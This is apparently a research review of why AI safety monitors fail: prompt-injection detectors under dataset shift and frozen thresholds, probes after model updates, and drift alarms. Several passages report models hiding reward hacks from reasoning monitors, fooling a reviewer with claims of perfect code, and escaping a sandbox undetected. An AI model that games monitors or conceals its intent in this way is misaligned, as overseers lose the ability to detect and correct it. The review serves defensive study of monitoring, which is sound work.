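The accuracy gaps range from about 1 to 25 points. They reflect missed attacks on datasets of attacks and false alarms on datasets of harmless text. The miss rate rose from 0.5% to 20.6% on Mosscap, which consists of attempts to extract a password, and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% on Enron. The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, and deepset's test portion has only 116 items, so its gap of 2.5 points could easily be chance.

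Easy harmless datasets make the average gap look smaller. With its source left out, the probe was still right on 99.6% of Dolly and 98.0% of OpenOrca, two collections of everyday instructions, so there was hardly any room for a fall. Suppose accuracy drops by 20 points on 10,000 hard items and not at all on 10,000 easy ones. The average drop is 10 points, and adding another 20,000 easy items cuts it to 5, although the detector is no better at anything. On five datasets that mix attacks with harmless items, Fomin found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points. (That figure leaves out BIPIA, a set of injections placed in emails, code and tables, which is 95% attacks. Including it raises the gap to 41.1.)

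Pooling can hide a high false-alarm rate on one source in the same way. Fomin also tested a language model as the detector, with four prompts. When prompted to act as a security analyst, the model caught 93% of indirect injections at a pooled false-alarm rate of 18.9%. But it flagged 91.1% of harmless BIPIA emails, the kind of text in which such injections are hidden.

The type of attack poorly predicted which datasets the probes would miss. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other. It caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Leaving out one dataset can still overstate accuracy on new attacks if a similar dataset stays in training. When Fomin left out whole categories instead, accuracy on the two harmful-request datasets fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

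Whether recognising datasets causes the gap is less clear. Fomin broke the activations into finer features and found that 14 of the 50 most influential lost at least half their weight when some dataset was left out. Deleting all features of this kind changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. Removing the directions that best identify datasets lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, and none of seven standard remedies raised it by more than 0.7 points. Fomin concludes that the signals for source and attack overlap, but does not claim that the shortcuts explain the gap.

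Kale and Vishwanath tested for a shortcut more directly. In the usual evaluation of injection probes for agents, the harmless examples come from other moments of the same attacked conversations. On such data, a simple classifier given only seven numbers about position and text length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. At a threshold of 0.5, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins.

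Adding clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data cut that to 17%, so part of the problem lies in the choice of training examples. In applications absent from training, the probe trained on the expanded data flagged 6% of clean twins, compared with 70% for the standard probe. But it also caught 58% of attacks written as plain text, down from 95% for the standard probe, a loss that false-alarm rates alone would not show.

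Accuracy can also differ widely within a single dataset. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% when three types of attack were missing from training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test rows shared their first 50 characters with a training row.

The gap isn't inevitable. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left each of four attack families out of training in turn and still had a mean recall of 99.98% with no false alarms. All four families are meant to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, so they may have more in common than Fomin's datasets do. The harmless prompts in training and testing also came from the same pool, so a detector could do well by flagging anything unlike that pool.

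### One threshold carried to other attacks

Fomin's probes had no threshold tuned for deployment. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested what happens when an operator tunes a detector's threshold on one source and uses it on others without retuning it. The study covered three released detectors, ProtectAI v2 and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. For each, Biswas set the threshold that flagged 1% of the 399 harmless prompts in the deepset dataset, then applied it to every other source. Each cell below gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of harmless items flagged.

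| Test set | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts (the tuning source) | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% |
| Scams or misinformation inserted in documents | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% |
| Instructions in documents that hijack the task | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% |
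| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | none / 46.0% | none / 19.2% | none / 13.0% |

Miss rates range from 1% to 97%, but not all of that variation comes from the shift, because the detectors already missed 53% to 84% of attacks on the source where Biswas tuned them. All three did much better on jailbreaks, which resemble the data their developers built them for. The larger Prompt Guard also missed fewer of the inserted scams than of the direct prompts.

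That last apparent improvement came with many false alarms. The frozen threshold flagged 14.5% of harmless documents, far above the 1% it was meant to allow. When Biswas retuned it to flag 1%, the miss rate on the scams rose from 21.7% to 68.3%, so most of the apparent skill on that set came from a threshold that had become too easy to cross.

ProtectAI had a worse problem, because it flagged harmless documents more often than attacks. It flagged 39.7% of harmless documents, 35.0% of documents with scams or misinformation, and 30.7% of those with a hijacking instruction. Its AUROC was 0.44 on the scams and misinformation and 0.42 on the hijacking instructions, below the 0.5 that random scores would give. Changing its threshold can't fix this, and at a 1% false-alarm rate it missed more than 98% of both kinds of attack.

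A fourth detector failed for a different reason, a threshold set too high for hijacking instructions. Biswas asked a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whether each text contained an injection, and used the probability of a "yes" as the score. These scores separated hijacking instructions from harmless text fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.909, but at the frozen threshold the detector missed 80.5% of the attacks and flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks. An operator who saw only the two miss rates, 80.5% here and 69.3% for ProtectAI, would probably replace Qwen when ProtectAI was the better one to replace.

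In a follow-up experiment, Biswas tested the same instructions alone and inside a document. ProtectAI gave harmlessly worded hijacking instructions an average score of 0.523 alone and 0.070 inside a document. The added length did not cause the drop. An instruction scored 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around it and 0.600 with the same amount of meaningless padding. Ordinary prose around an instruction seems to lower this detector's score. This failure differs from the long-prompt failure of Google's probes, since the longest document-based input in the main test was only 206 tokens.

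The detectors missed some attacks that work. Biswas ran the 210 document injections against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with no other defence, and 41% succeeded. Attacks that the two larger detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

However, these figures rest on few examples. The set with scams and misinformation has 60 attacks, and ProtectAI's 65.0% miss rate on that set has a 95% interval of 53% to 77%. All the documents come from BIPIA. Biswas also had to decide which BIPIA instructions counted as attacks, and dropped categories such as requests to recommend a book because a detector is arguably right to let those through. In an earlier run that included them, attacks and harmless documents received almost the same scores.

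In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found the same instability in other detectors. They tuned thresholds on one set of data and froze them. One detector's recall fell to 43.5% on prompts about code. Another kept its recall on legal text, but its false-alarm rate there reached 25.2%. They also trained one design five times, changing only the random starting point, and the best threshold on the tuning data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. All five versions did about equally well on familiar data. If attacks and harmless prompts score far apart on that data, almost any threshold between them works, and the choice matters only when new text scores in between.

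Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, froze thresholds in the same way and tried three outside test sets. A different kind of detector performed best on each. A simple model based on word frequencies did best on the set whose harmless prompts imitate attacks. They also tested a commercial-style scanner built on ProtectAI v2, but for this test they chose a new threshold for each set to allow 5% false alarms. The scanner caught 0.3% of attacks on the set with attack-like harmless prompts, but on a more conventional set it had the highest recall of the detectors compared.

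The choice of harmless text used for tuning can also affect how well a detector works. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines jailbreak detectors whose thresholds are meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. Thresholds tuned on Dolly, one of the easy datasets in Fomin's collection, flagged more than 5% of real users' prompts in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. When thresholds were tuned on real users' prompts instead, one detector caught only 11.2% of a family of 850 attacks, despite an AUROC of 0.940 on them. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would be impractical to use.

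### Confident misses and the calibration error

Some systems treat a detector's score as a probability and send uncertain cases to a person or a larger model. Biswas therefore measured the detectors' confidence when they missed an attack, calculated as 1 − *p*, where *p* is the detector's stated probability of an attack. The average was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and test set with at least ten misses.

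Much of this result follows from the thresholds, which were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. A miss is an attack that scores below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.004, every miss has a confidence above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, which is two to thirty times lower than the threshold. So the misses were not borderline cases, and a rule that sent scores near 0.5 for review would not have found them. A cascade of the kind Google tested would clear them at its first stage.

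An average taken over all traffic can conceal such misses. The usual calibration error sorts items into bins by stated probability. In bin *b*, with $n_b$ of the *N* items, let $\bar p_b$ be the average stated probability and $a_b$ the share of items that really are attacks. The pooled calibration error is

$$E_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_b - a_b \rvert$$

Biswas proves that *m* confident misses add at most *m*/*N* to this figure. Suppose we first label the *m* missed attacks as harmless, then correct the labels. If $k_b$ of them are in bin *b*, the correction raises $a_b$ by $k_b/n_b$ and does not change $\bar p_b$, so the gap in that bin grows by at most $k_b/n_b$. The bin has weight $n_b/N$, so it adds at most $k_b/N$ to the total, and summing over the bins gives at most *m*/*N*.

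For example, suppose a detector gives each of 10,000 items a 0.001 probability of being an attack, and 50 of them are attacks. All the items fall in one bin, where the true share of attacks is 0.005, so the pooled calibration error is 0.004. That looks excellent, even though the detector has not distinguished any of the attacks from other items. With the labels uncorrected, the error would have been 0.001, so the 50 misses added 0.003, which is within the limit of 50/10,000 = 0.005.

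Biswas instead computes the calibration error on attacks alone. The true share of attacks in each bin is then 1, so the error equals one minus the average score the detector gives attacks. In the example it is 0.999, and adding harmless traffic doesn't change it.

The clearest measured case is the larger Prompt Guard model, tested on scams and misinformation in documents. Its pooled calibration error was 0.062, but its error on attacks alone was 0.907. Only 60 of the 838 test items were attacks, so they could have added at most 0.072 to the pooled error, even if the detector had scored every one at zero.

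The detector caught 47 of the 60 attacks at the frozen threshold, so the attack-only error of 0.907 is not a miss rate. The error is high because the average attack scored only 0.093, and most of it comes from attacks the detector caught. With that average, at most 11 of the 60 attacks can have scored 0.5 or more, so an operator who kept the customary threshold of 0.5 would have missed at least 49.

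A well-calibrated detector can still have a high attack-only error. About 7.2% of the items in this set were attacks, so a detector that gave every item a probability of 7.2% would be perfectly calibrated, with a pooled error of zero, but its attack-only error would be 0.928. The attack-only error measures how strongly a detector reacts to attacks, while the pooled error measures whether its probabilities match how often attacks occur in the traffic. An operator who plans to act on the scores needs both, along with the miss rate at the threshold in use.

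### Public prompts against new ones

Developers may also have trained detectors on the test prompts, knowingly or not, because public attack collections circulate for years. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrail models, which are language models trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. The attacks are mostly harmful requests and jailbreaks, with few hidden instructions. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was 33.8%.

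Accuracy here counts harmful prompts refused and harmless prompts allowed, and the two sets have very different shares of harmless prompts. By the category counts, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guardrail that allowed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, and would appear to have lost 31 points.

Young's totals make it possible to separate the two effects. Qwen3Guard was right on 767 (82.0%) of all 935 harmful prompts and on 49 of the 145 new prompts. Only 10 of the new prompts were harmless, so it refused between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts, and therefore between 718 and 728 of the 800 public ones. The same calculation for three other guardrails gives the recall columns below, which count an answer that fits neither label as a miss.

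| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard detected a much smaller share of harmful prompts in the new set, with recall dropping by between 53 and 62 points. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points because the mix of harmful and harmless prompts changed, although Young reports the fall as a failure to generalise. It caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Its accuracy was higher on the public set because it allowed nearly all the harmless prompts there.

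Some of the new labels are open to dispute. Under them, a guardrail should refuse a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and a customer's plea for a late refund after a grandmother's death. Two people who labelled the prompts agreed closely, but their agreement doesn't settle whether a guardrail should refuse such prompts. At least 80 of the 135 harmful labels would have to be wrong for Qwen3Guard's miss rate on the new set to match its public one. That seems unlikely, though 75 of the prompts are framed as research or business enquiries, where harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, so they may be harder to catch than typical attacks.

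Either training on the public prompts or a difference in style could explain the fall. Young says the data are not enough to separate the two explanations. A guardrail that had memorised old attacks would need to be tested on new prompts, while one that reacted only to blunt wording would need different training.

Fomin, Biswas and Young each worked alone, and Biswas's and Young's papers are preprints. Other teams found similar failures, which makes the general pattern more credible. But the studies are not fully independent, because they repeatedly use the same public collections, and four of them use the deepset prompts. A quirk of one collection could therefore appear as a finding in several papers.

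All these experiments compare one test set with another. Biswas cites work in which the miss rates of deployed filters rose over months as attacks evolved, but no experiment here tracked a detector over such a period. Young's new prompts were new to the guardrails, but they were not necessarily the attacks that arrived next. Several of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023. A fall in recall from about 90% to about a third indicates how far detection can drop when the source changes, but not how soon an operator would face such a drop or how long it would last.

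## Changes to the monitored model or to the policy it must follow

A monitor can fail even when the incoming text stays the same, because the developer has changed the model underneath it. A linear probe gives each item the score *w* · *x* + *b*, where *x* is the item's activations, *w* the learned weights and *b* an offset. Retraining the model changes the activations. If it moves an item's activations by δ, the new score is

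$$w \cdot (x + \delta) + b = (w \cdot x + b) + w \cdot \delta$$

If *w* · δ is about the same for every item, all the scores rise or fall by about the same amount. The probe still ranks harmful items above harmless ones, but a frozen threshold now flags too many or too few items. If *w* · δ varies widely from item to item, the probe no longer ranks the items reliably, and changing the threshold can't fix that. A shift at right angles to *w* doesn't affect the score.

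A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning depends on the model writing down what it is doing rather than on these coordinates, but retraining can also change whether the model does that.

### Simulated drift

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated model updates by adding noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers a model computes to represent a text. They did not retrain a language model. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of 7,000. They then kept the classifier fixed and added noise to the embeddings of 2,000 test comments. In the Gaussian version, they added a separate random number with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and rescaled the result to length 1.

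The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.90 to about 0.51, which is near chance. The fall was abrupt, with AUROC down less than 5% below σ = 0.01 and near chance above σ = 0.02. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator watching it would have seen a modest dip, even though the classifier was now right on just 51.7% of comments. The 21-point gap between confidence and accuracy accounts for most of the rise in calibration error, from 1.2% to 22.6%. (A caption in the same paper puts the rise at 6.1% to 26.9%.)

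Under the paper's own formula, Gaussian drift with σ = 0.02 turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees, although the paper describes it as a drift of 2% of the embedding's length, or about one degree. The formula adds noise of size σ to each of 896 coordinates, which gives the noise a total length of about σ√896, or 0.6. The sharp drop in performance between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.028 therefore corresponds to turns of roughly 17 to 40 degrees, and doesn't show that a tiny change breaks a classifier.

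In another version of the drift, Sahoo and colleagues added the same small vector to every embedding. This should move all the scores by almost the same amount and leave the AUROC nearly unchanged, yet they report that every kind of drift lowered the AUROC to between 0.46 and 0.52. Either the code differs from the published formula or something else lowered the AUROC.

The paper also concludes that instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) makes toxic text harder to separate from harmless text. By one measure, separation was 19% lower in the tuned model. But the tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the untuned one 0.6 billion, so the difference in size could have caused the drop.

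Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may cause a different kind of drift, and they list the size of drift in production as an open question. There is good reason to expect a difference. Gaussian noise moves each comment in its own random direction, so two nearly identical comments can move apart. Retraining instead produces one new set of weights for every text, so similar texts tend to move together.

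### Probes carried to real successors

Tests on real models are more encouraging. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which had not yet been trained to chat. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of the same base model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training that base on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model.

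The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees between the base and successor models. Changes in the probes' AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which unsafe requests share alarming words with safe ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

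A probe keeps most of its separation between the two classes after a turn of this size. If the successor separates the classes as widely as before, but along a direction turned by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. For the reasoning models, cos θ was between 0.82 and 0.86, and the probes actually kept between 0.88 and 0.98 of the separation. The activations for individual prompts also turned in these models, by about 16 to 38 degrees (cosines of 0.96 to 0.79 between old and new activations). The Gaussian noise destroyed the toxicity classifier at roughly the same angles, so how far activations move is a poor predictor of how much a monitor is damaged.

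Some updates barely change a model's activations. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that models trained further by reinforcement learning alone had activations with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the originals. Tsatsos excluded these models because their activations had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after such a change.

These results don't test the frozen threshold, because the AUROC would stay the same even if every score on the successor had risen enough to flag most harmless prompts. Tsatsos also fed in the prompts as raw text, without the formatting that a chat product adds. Even before the model changed, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of one benchmark's harmless prompts, which were chosen because they sound harmful.

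Other studies suggest that the outcome depends on where the probe reads and how its designers built it. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base models and their finished versions. It measured separation by d′, the number of standard deviations between the average scores of two groups. At positions within the text, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15. At the position where the model forms its answer, the probes transferred only partially, and for one model transfer was near zero on newspaper text. A probe that reads the last token before the answer may therefore be riskier to reuse than one that reads the prompt.

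*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes on successive versions of models during their initial training. The probes predicted performance rather than harm, but the versions came from a real sequence of updates. One probe design, trained on the model at step 200,000, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final model. Another design's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later versions.

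Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder, because the two models' coordinates have no reason to match. Tsatsos cites work from 2024 in which a probe direction for hidden backdoors carried over between models with the same base but not between different bases. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tries to match the coordinates of two models using ordinary unlabelled text. The simplest probes, which use only the difference between the two classes' averages, transferred best. Even within a family, probes can be unreliable. According to PulseAugur's *AI safety monitors show fragility after model updates study finds*, a June 2026 paper by Evan Duan that benchmarks how probes go stale found them fragile after updates.

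### Training pressure on written reasoning

Google has published an example of training that changed what a model wrote. To estimate how training affects written reasoning, it analysed a small existing run that put direct pressure on the reasoning and did not contribute to any production model. Google looked at what happened to reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly.

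*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes three measurements from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, and solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

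The fall in open discussion could be misleading, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the run began with 100 hacks in a fixed number of tasks, and that hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them. Silent hacks would then rise from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would fall only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking-related words would see a 61% drop and might think the problem was going away. The lowest possible miss rate for a monitor that can catch only the hacks a model mentions would have more than tripled.

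OpenAI had studied the same problem in March 2025. *CoT Monitoring* used one language model to read another's chain of thought and added the monitor's verdict to the training reward. Light training of this kind produced more capable and better-behaved agents. Under heavier pressure, the models learned to hide their intent, as thezvi recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Google's comparison run suggests hiding the reasoning from whatever grades the model as a precaution.

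### Spillover from one monitor to another

Developers might hope to train against one monitor and keep another in reserve as an independent check. Researchers at Aether Research tested whether the reserve monitor stays reliable. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on coding problems where it could cheat by writing the answers to a visible test into its code. The model earned a reward for passing the test and lost some of it if a chosen monitor flagged its work as suspicious. The researchers then checked the monitors they had not trained against.

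A weak and a strong language model served as reviewers, with starting AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.99, alongside two probes. The probes read the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model, so any decline came from changes in what the trained model wrote, not from shifted activations. Shifted activations are a separate problem that can arise without any penalty. *The Probe Went Silent*, by bigsnarfdude, summarises earlier work in which ordinary training on a task moved the concept that a fixed probe was reading.

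The Aether team separated two kinds of failure. A monitor is *evaded* if it comes to give hacks lower suspicion scores, and *degraded* if it gets worse at telling hacks from honest work. Suppose hacks score 0.9 on average and honest solutions 0.5, with a threshold of 0.7. If training lowers the averages to 0.5 and 0.1 and the spread stays the same, the old threshold misses most hacks. The monitor still separates hacks from honest solutions as well as before, so lowering the threshold to 0.3 would restore its performance, but a new threshold alone would not fix a degraded monitor.

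Training against a probe degraded all the language model reviewers, and training against the weak reviewer degraded the probes. But training against the strong reviewer made most of the other monitors better at spotting hacks, and the model rarely fooled that reviewer. Most monitors also got slightly worse when the researchers trained the model without any monitor penalty, so part of the decline was not spillover.

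In one run against the weak reviewer, the model began declaring hundreds of times that its code was perfect. This fooled the weak reviewer completely. The strong reviewer rated everything as more suspicious, including honest solutions, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. An evaluation that measured only missed hacks would not have found this decline, because the strong reviewer's errors were false alarms.

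The experiments used one starting model and one coding environment, and the uncertainty on individual effects is wide. They are good evidence that spillover can happen, but they don't show which pairs of monitors it will affect. The monitors that degraded tended to degrade gradually over the run, so testing a reserve monitor several times during training would catch more than a single test at the end, provided the developer doesn't start using the reserve monitor's results to choose training runs.

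Another option is to refit the probe as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does this after every update to the model, either by continuing from the probe's current weights or by starting from scratch. Refitting can help a probe find a concept after its representation has moved in the model's activations, but it doesn't help a reviewer who relies on written evidence that the model no longer produces.

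### Tracking how monitorable a model is

If training can change how easy a model is to monitor, developers need to measure this for each version. Guan, Wang and colleagues argue for this in the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a stated property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent will cause harm, so it depends on the monitor as well as the model. They argue that if monitorability declines over time, developers should rely less on written reasoning.

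A monitor's performance is hard to compare across versions of a model because the versions misbehave at different rates, and precision changes with that rate. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI therefore multiply recall by one minus the false-alarm rate, which gives a score that doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is. A monitor with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate scores 0.98. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random half the time scores 0.25.

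They also found a problem with pooling results from their own tests. Some of these tests add something to the prompt, such as a hint at the answer, and ask whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the model. If a monitor is right about all 900 runs without a hint but only 20 of the 100 runs in which the model ignored one, its pooled accuracy is 92%. The researchers instead use the square root of the product of the two accuracy rates, which gives 45%.

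The score still merges misses with false alarms. A monitor with 50% recall and no false alarms scores the same as one that catches everything and flags half of all harmless items. A developer who tracks only this score could overlook a change from one kind of error to the other. The OpenAI team avoids this problem for many of its tests by publishing the two rates separately.

In tests of models up to GPT-5 Thinking, longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. When the researchers deliberately penalised the content of the reasoning, the tests detected the resulting drop in monitorability. The researchers expect better-behaved models to produce fewer bad actions to test a monitor on, so they also include neutral questions, such as which theorem a model used to solve a problem.

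Newer models give more cause for concern. In its tests of models before release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the properties that monitoring relies on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One is models' need to write out their working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models tested could do this only for problems of up to about 6 minutes. A monitor that relies on written reasoning may have nothing to read when a task falls within a model's range.

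AISI also had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. The 45% figure is the relevant one for evaluating the monitor. The model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs, which is closer to the overall risk in that test.

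These are all comparisons between versions on fixed tests, so they show that a new model can be harder to monitor, but not how a live monitor performed in the days after a release. Few organisations collect even this much data. In *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier AISI report based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues recommended that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on. AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because many of these properties are not routinely tracked.

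### A new policy for an old classifier

A change of policy is also a transition, even if the model and its traffic stay the same. As in the first section's example, widening the definition of harm can immediately raise a monitor's miss rate. The developer then has to retrain the monitor, replace it or correct its decisions.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, take the last approach. Their method leaves a safety classifier as it is and adds small probes that read its internal activations. The probes estimate the probability that the classifier's verdict disagrees with the deployer's written policy. If a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the method reverses it.

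Sandoval and Topcu use "regime" to mean the classifier's own verdict, safe or unsafe, rather than a set of deployment conditions. They fit a separate probe for each verdict because strong signs of harm make a "safe" verdict more likely to be wrong and an "unsafe" verdict more likely to be right, and a single linear probe can't easily represent both. Separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a shared one in all 60 paired comparisons.

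The error rate among items given the same verdict is different from a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful, and it misses 40 of those and flags 99 harmless ones. Its miss rate is 40%, but it passes 9,841 items, so only about 0.4% of its "safe" verdicts are wrong. A developer who reported that 0.4% as a regime-conditional error rate would make the classifier look much better, because the figure is about a hundredth of the miss rate.

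Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers on two public collections of prompts and replies, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. A language model supplied the correct labels by applying the written policy.

| Classifier and dataset | Verdicts that match the policy | Missed harmful items recovered | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
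| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement with the policy rose in every row, but this figure pools harmful and harmless items, so it depends on the share that are harmful. Beaver's large gain on PKU-SafeRLHF came with almost five times as many false alarms. If harmful items were very rare and the false-alarm rates stayed the same, nearly all its errors would be false alarms, and the correction would lower its agreement from about 98% to 91%. In three of the six rows, the false-alarm rate also fell, so the correction would help there even if harm were rare. A deployer would need to recalibrate the probes on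 traffic with a realistic base rate before relying on them.

The test closest to a change of policy used a rule that two of the classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver, had never learned. The rule treats a reply that agrees to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful itself. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the two classifiers' recall was about 12 percentage points lower for this rule than for the rules in their training. The correction narrowed the gap to 1.8 points or less. On WildGuardMix, it also helped, but a gap remained. The correction made almost no difference for WildGuard, which had learned the rule in its original training and already caught 91% of violations on PKU-SafeRLHF.

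The rule was new to the classifiers, but the probes had learned the policy from labelled examples. The classifiers' activations evidently contained information about agreeing to help that was not reflected in their verdicts. If a rule concerned something that a classifier doesn't represent at all, the classifier would probably need retraining. The method also requires access to the activations. Probes given only the classifier's final score recovered fewer of the missed items in every comparison, by 9 to 49 percentage points.

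The study compares classifiers with and without the correction, but it doesn't track a classifier before and after a new rule takes effect. Until someone has labelled examples under the new policy and fitted the probes, the old classifier will continue to miss the same cases.

A further experiment, by Sandoval and Topcu, gives a rough idea of how much labelling a transition needs. They mixed ten unfamiliar categories of harm into recorded traffic, one at a time, and refitted the probes whenever a drift alarm went off, with 300 new labels per attempt and at most four attempts. In 79 of 100 episodes, the refitted probes came within 5 points of the earlier standard for both recall and false alarms. The median episode used 600 labels. But only 44 of those 79 refits improved recall over the probes they replaced, and the recall estimates had standard errors of 3 to 7 points. In some of the successful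 episodes, therefore, the new category may have done little damage, or the check may have been too small to detect it.

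## Detecting a shift in live traffic

A developer rarely knows a monitor's error rates while it is running, because labelling items can take days or weeks. A drift alarm can be used instead. It tracks data that needs no labels, usually the monitor's own scores, and goes off when their distribution changes. New users, an attack campaign or an update to the monitored model can all cause such a change.

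*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general form of these alarms. Each interaction produces a score, a running statistic summarises the scores so far, and the alarm goes off the first time the statistic exceeds a limit. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay, which is the number of interactions (or the time) between the change and the alarm. Neither the false alarm rate nor the delay means much alone, since an alarm that is always on has no delay.

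### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a stream

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a standard drift alarm based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures how far apart two sets of numbers are. The alarm first stores 100 or 200 scores from harmless prompts as a frozen reference. It then keeps a sliding window of the same number of recent scores, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives. For every possible score *x*, it compares the share of scores at or below *x* in the window with the share in the reference, and takes the largest difference:

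$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{window}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|$$

If 90 of the 100 reference scores are at or below 0.1, but only 60 of the latest 100 are, then *D* is at least 0.30.

The alarm goes off when *D* exceeds a threshold. Leong set the threshold by running the test on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recording the largest *D* in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those maxima. The maximum is the right figure because the alarm recomputes *D* after every item, so it has many chances to go off by accident.

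### Eight hundred simulated changes

Leong tested 800 streams, one for each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window lengths. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, and was paired with a separate stream of harmless prompts. A detection counted only if the alarm first went off after the shift began and never went off on the paired stream.

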